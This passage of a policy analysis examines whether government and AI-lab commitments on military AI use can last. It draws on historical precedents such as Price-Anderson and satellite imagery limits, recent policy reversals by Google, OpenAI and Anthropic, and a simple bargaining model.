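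The memorandum also requires a review every year instead of every ten, and this change may matter more in the long run. As a hypothetical example, if each review carried a 10 per cent chance that officials would weaken the policy, the chance of at least one weakening in a decade would rise from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent. Annual reviews could also let officials fix mistakes sooner, but they will end the long periods in which nobody had to decide whether to keep the directive, and the directive has benefited from those periods.

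Military support for the review could weaken as well. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", which he hopes to establish by October 2027 with legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). The command is meant to get autonomous systems to troops quickly, so its commander would have more reason than earlier generals to see a long review as an obstacle. But the commander would also take the blame for a weapon that failed.

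### Price-Anderson and nuclear liability

Congress gave the nuclear industry a much firmer promise. In the 1950s companies would not build power reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided up to $500 million more in government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. The government then signed an indemnity agreement with each reactor operator. The law also covers contractors who run nuclear sites for the government, including weapons plants.

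This directly addressed time inconsistency. A reactor is expensive and has no other use, so a company that has built one is in the same position as the lab that has already spent its 40. After a serious accident, voters would want the company to pay everything, and a government without a prior commitment would be tempted to agree.

Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently in 2024, when it extended the act to the end of 2065. The authority to cover new reactors has lapsed more than once, including for about a year from August 1987, but reactors that already had agreements kept their cover. An AI statute could likewise provide that its expiry would stop only new agreements. A lab that had already signed would then keep its condition until its contract ended, even if opponents blocked renewal. The benefit would be smaller than for a reactor,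 because a reactor runs for decades and Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was to last two years.

Critics called the cap a subsidy that would leave accident victims without full compensation, and a group of North Carolina residents and environmentalists challenged it in court. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. Congress had already met part of the objection in 1975, when it began replacing the government's money with a pool that reactor operators must pay into after a large accident. By the mid-2020s, the total available was around $16 billion. In 1988, Congress also let the Energy Department fine the contractors it indemnifies if they break nuclear safety rules. The companies kept their protection, but they paid more for it at each renewal and accepted safety enforcement in return.

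Much of the credit goes to the statute, the individual agreements and an industry with strong reasons to lobby for renewal, but luck mattered at least as much. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the private cover, so taxpayers have never had to pay for an accident at a commercial reactor under the act. Congress has said that it will do whatever is necessary to compensate the public if damage exceeds the cap. No one knows whether it would leave the companies' protection intact after a disaster costing $100 billion.

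### Satellite imagery

In commercial satellite imaging, it was the government that wanted limits. A 1992 law let private companies photograph the Earth from space under a federal licence. In 1994, the Clinton administration allowed them to sell much sharper images but reserved the power, known as shutter control, to stop a company from collecting or selling images during a crisis.

The United States had an obvious occasion to use shutter control when it attacked Afghanistan in October 2001. Instead, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all images of the area from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite, for about $1.9 million a month, and let the deal end after two months. Paying avoided a lawsuit from news organisations, which had argued that shutter control violated the First Amendment, and made a willing seller of a company that might have resisted. The Pentagon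 could similarly have offered to pay Anthropic for an exception to its bans, though Anthropic might have refused any price.

Limits on the sharpness of commercial satellite images lasted longer, but the government relaxed them when foreign companies caught up. For years American companies could not sell ordinary customers images in which each pixel covered less than 50 centimetres of ground. In 2014 the Commerce Department relaxed the limit to 25 centimetres after the largest American company, DigitalGlobe, complained about foreign competition. Rules issued in 2020 put the lightest conditions on satellites whose images are similar to those customers can already buy abroad. Competition also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. However, the government relaxed its own limits on satellite companies to help them compete, whereas the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits that Anthropic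 had placed on the Pentagon.

One limit was set by a statute, which since 1996 has barred American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. Because Congress had tied the limit to what foreign companies sold, it could loosen without a new vote. Yet regulators kept it at two metres until 2020, when they moved it to 40 centimetres, although a European company had been selling images four times as sharp as the old limit for years. The statute preserved the principle, but much of the delay arose because officials kept to habit and few people objected. Parties that tie an AI condition to a measurable fact, such as the result of a reliability test, would therefore also need to say who must check it and how often.

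Government purchases kept the American companies in business, but those purchases were less secure than they looked. In 2010 the mapping agency's successor signed ten-year agreements with DigitalGlobe and a rival, GeoEye, worth up to $7.3 billion in total, which the government renewed one year at a time. When budgets tightened in 2012, it declined to renew GeoEye's agreement in full, and GeoEye merged with DigitalGlobe within months. This broke no contract, because the government had never promised to buy for all ten years. Awards of "up to" $200 million to AI labs similarly let the government spend less than the full amount.

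### The five cases compared

| Case and original promise | Who wanted to change it | What the change cost them | What survived | What preserved it | Luck or weak opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-12: an aircraft for at most about $4.8 billion | Cheney, after costs rose | Two decades in court; the Navy recovered $400 million in kind | The government's claim, not the aircraft | Money at stake | No president had a political reason to concede |
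| JEDI: one cloud supplier for up to ten years | Amazon, then Biden's officials | Little in payments, but almost two years of delay | Commercial cloud buying, with four suppliers | Military need and several suppliers | Microsoft had barely started work and did not fight |
| Directive 3000.09: senior review and "appropriate" human judgment | Nobody with power until 2026, when Trump ordered an update | Almost nothing, since a secretary can reissue it | The 2023 text, pending the update | Military support, habit and a waiver for urgent needs | The ten-year deadline fell under a friendly administration |
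| Price-Anderson: a cap on nuclear liability | Critics of the subsidy | A failed lawsuit and repeated losses in Congress | The cap, with the industry paying for more of the cover | Statute, signed agreements and industry lobbying | No accident exceeded private insurance |
| Satellite imagery: limits on what companies could sell | American companies facing foreign rivals | Years of lobbying | Licensing, with much looser limits | Statute and the government's buying power | Few customers objected to the limit on Israel |

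Two of the four arrangements that outlasted a change of president in some form had statutory backing, consistent with what Lewis and Guasch found in larger samples. But Directive 3000.09 lasted more than a decade without a statute, so an arrangement can last without one when officials have little to gain from changing it. A statute also did not stop the government from loosening limits on satellite images once foreign companies sold equivalent ones.

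Among the five cases, signed contracts did worst at preserving what they promised, though this partly reflects the choice of cases. The A-12 and JEDI are famous because they failed, while the Pentagon has completed thousands of contracts that get little attention. Price-Anderson is well known because it succeeded. Five different cases could make statutes look weaker and contracts stronger.

The cases also differ in whom the promise restrained. The A-12 contract limited what the Navy would pay, JEDI gave one company a position that its rivals wanted, Price-Anderson protected suppliers from lawsuits, and the imagery rules bound the companies. Only Directive 3000.09 limits how the military may use a technology, and the military wrote it, can waive it and decides what "appropriate" means. None of the five cases shows the government keeping a limit on its own conduct that a supplier had demanded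 and that commanders badly wanted to remove. Anthropic asked for such a limit in 2026, so these cases offer no direct precedent for success.

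## When the labs change their own terms

A government that relies on a lab's model has to guess what the lab's executives will want in a few years, just as the lab has to guess what the government will want. Google left one military AI project in 2018, promised not to build AI for weapons, and withdrew that promise in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened limits they had set for themselves.

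### Google and the Pentagon

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI tools that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the deal as part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government. According to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018, and several resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Google broke no agreement, because it kept working until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, but the Pentagon lost a supplier because Google's employees objected. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts.

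A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google said it would not design or deploy weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It would still help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, among other things. Google called the principles "concrete standards" but also announced a "willingness to adapt" them. It had made the promise to its employees and the public, neither of whom could enforce it.

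The promise cost Google business at first. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. By December 2022 it had a place on JEDI's successor. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump's inauguration, Google removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI* gives three reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments had published frameworks of their own, and democracies should lead in a global competition. It does not mention weapons. Google now decides case by case whether the benefits of such work "substantially outweigh" the risks, a test that the 2018 principles had applied alongside the outright exclusions.

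Five months later Google took one of the Pentagon's four awards of up to $200 million. The Intercept found that the contracts covered prototypes for uses from "warfighting" to logistics. Google's April 2026 deal for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks amended an existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google therefore agreed to looser terms partway through the contract, which Anthropic had refused to do two months earlier.

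### OpenAI and Anthropic

| Change | Earlier promise | Made to | What replaced it | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use of its models for "military and warfare" | Users and the public | A ban on using them to develop weapons or harm people | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cyber defence |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The same usage limits for government as for other customers | Users and the public | Exceptions for selected agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence | Letting governments put the model to beneficial use |
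| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Staff and the public | A weighing of benefits against risks | Global competition and changes in the technology |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities | Staff and the public | Modest fixed commitments, public goals and regular risk reports | One company cannot contain the risk if its rivals do not act |

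OpenAI's old wording could exclude a customer for being a military, even if the work was harmless. OpenAI gave the example of helping a Pentagon research agency secure open-source software. Under the new wording, only the use mattered. In December 2024 the company went further and partnered with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

Under its 2024 exceptions, Anthropic still prohibited weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By its own account, it later offered to allow the Pentagon all uses except those covered by its two bans. Anthropic had therefore already loosened its terms considerably before it refused to go further in February 2026.

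Anthropic's larger reversal concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. The plan required stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic replaced the plan on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline over military use. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year.

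Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections whatever its rivals do. Stronger protections, such as security against theft by most hostile states, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still requires the company to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. If a reckless rival is close behind, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to.

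Among its reasons for the change, the company said that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had turned against regulation, and that one lab might be unable to achieve the highest levels of security alone. Anthropic (2026) cites a finding that the top level is "currently not possible". The first and third reasons are things the company learned after making the promise, which can justify changing it. But competition also made the old promise harder to keep, and according to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition".

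In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment but came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. From its second version on, the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than that, and some critics concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

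A smaller revision fits the theory of time inconsistency more closely. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand at that level. It explained that the dangers did not depend much on an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but Anthropic had to do little to meet the stricter standard while no model required it, and it narrowed the standard just when it would have had to comply.

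### The same executives, different incentives

Turnover explains many reversals in government but few of these. Pichai ran Google in both 2018 and 2025, and Altman and Amodei led their companies before and after each change. Google did replace Greene in early 2019, and its cloud business resumed seeking defence work under her successor. But Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and then co-wrote the 2025 post announcing the new principles. Alex Turner (turntrout), a researcher who resigned over the Pentagon deal, notes that Hassabis still says "nothing's changed about our principles", which could be true only if the principles never depended on the written exclusion.

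Competition is a better explanation, and two of the three companies gave it themselves. A lab that holds out while its rivals sell gives up revenue without preventing the use it objects to. Google defended its 2026 deal by saying it was proud to join a "broad consortium" of suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Refusal had also become more dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, notes that Google could cite the legal and business risks of saying no, which Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk had just made clear.

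Google's staff had meanwhile lost much of their power. The 4,000 who signed in 2018 were nearly 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce. About 1,000 signed the 2026 letter, roughly 0.5 per cent of a much larger workforce. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees, and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network they once used to organise. Some staff didn't know the deal existed. Those who signed the letter asked Google to refuse all classified work because they saw no other way to prevent harmful uses, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the deal anyway and has not reversed it, although DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise that May (Fortune, *DeepMind*) and the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns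 in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

OpenAI's staff and customers did better in March 2026, when their protests led to stricter language on surveillance. They could work from extracts OpenAI had published of its terms, whereas Google published none. OpenAI's users could also cancel their subscriptions.

Investors' role is harder to see. Google's founders hold about 51 per cent of the votes in its parent company, so outside shareholders could not have forced the 2025 change. The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman in November 2023, but pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff helped to bring him back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them were about to sell shares, so staff do not always oppose commercial interests. OpenAI dropped its military ban two months after his return, but no public evidence connects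 the two events.

### How each side protects itself

Suppose the government in the worked example spends 60 fitting its systems to the lab's model, and its gain of 120 is what remains after that expense. Its contract follows whatever usage policy the lab has in force. If the lab's executives later ban the main use, the government loses the 60 and gains nothing. Let q be the chance of that. The government then expects to gain

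120(1 − q) − 60q = 120 − 180q.

Unrestricted terms that the lab cannot tighten are worth 150 to the government whatever the lab's executives do, so the government would pay up to 30 + 180q extra for them. The lab values its safety condition at 80. If q is zero, the government will offer at most 30, and the lab keeps the condition. Once q passes about 0.28, the government will offer more than 80, and a lab that cares only about its total payoff will sell. A lab may therefore lose the limits it wanted to keep because the government doubts that the lab's policies will last.

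The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" makes sense in these terms. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's contract partly because the contract's structure removed the risk of a supplier disabling a model mid-operation. Yet since 2018 the labs have mostly changed their policies in the military's favour. Unrestricted terms would not have kept Google on Maven, because it left after finishing its contract. Only a second supplier protects the government against a lab leaving when its contract ends.

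A lab that expects officials to loosen their own rules will want filters that work without the government's cooperation. But the lab's future executives could tighten those filters overnight, which raises the government's estimate of q. Google agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its own. A contract could instead fix the filters for its term and require both parties to approve any change except an urgent security repair. That would protect the government if the lab later wanted to tighten the filters, and would also protect the public if the lab became more willing to loosen them.

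### Trusts, boards and public benefit status

Several labs have tried to bind their future executives through company structure. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, but it never disclosed the members. DeepMind later sought a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2019 Google also appointed an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it just over a week later after staff objected to one of its members. None of these bodies could defend the weapons exclusion in 2025.

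Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This makes it safer for them to turn down money, as they did when they refused the Pentagon's terms, but does not oblige them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, usually 2 per cent, can sue over how directors strike the balance. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did by May 2024. The public learned of that change from CNBC more than a year later.

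Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Yet the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy merely "in consultation with" the Trust, and a large enough majority of shareholders can alter the Trust's powers without its consent. The policy has gone through nine versions in under three years, including the one that ended the pause commitment. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic (2026)). The Trust could use these powers to expose a weakened safeguard, but not to restore it.

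When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can enforce them. Its directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. A later chief executive could not cancel these commitments alone. But the commitments don't specify which military uses are acceptable. When OpenAI listed the protections in its Pentagon agreement, it named its filters, its security-cleared staff and the contract, but did not mention the safety committee.

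An internal review at Google is the clearest sign that such a device can still stop a project. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It did so even though the reviewers no longer had a written ban on weapons to apply. Two months later, however, Google signed the much broader classified deal. The board committees that companies promised in the September 2026 accord will face the same problem if they can question individual projects but the executives they oversee can rewrite the policy.
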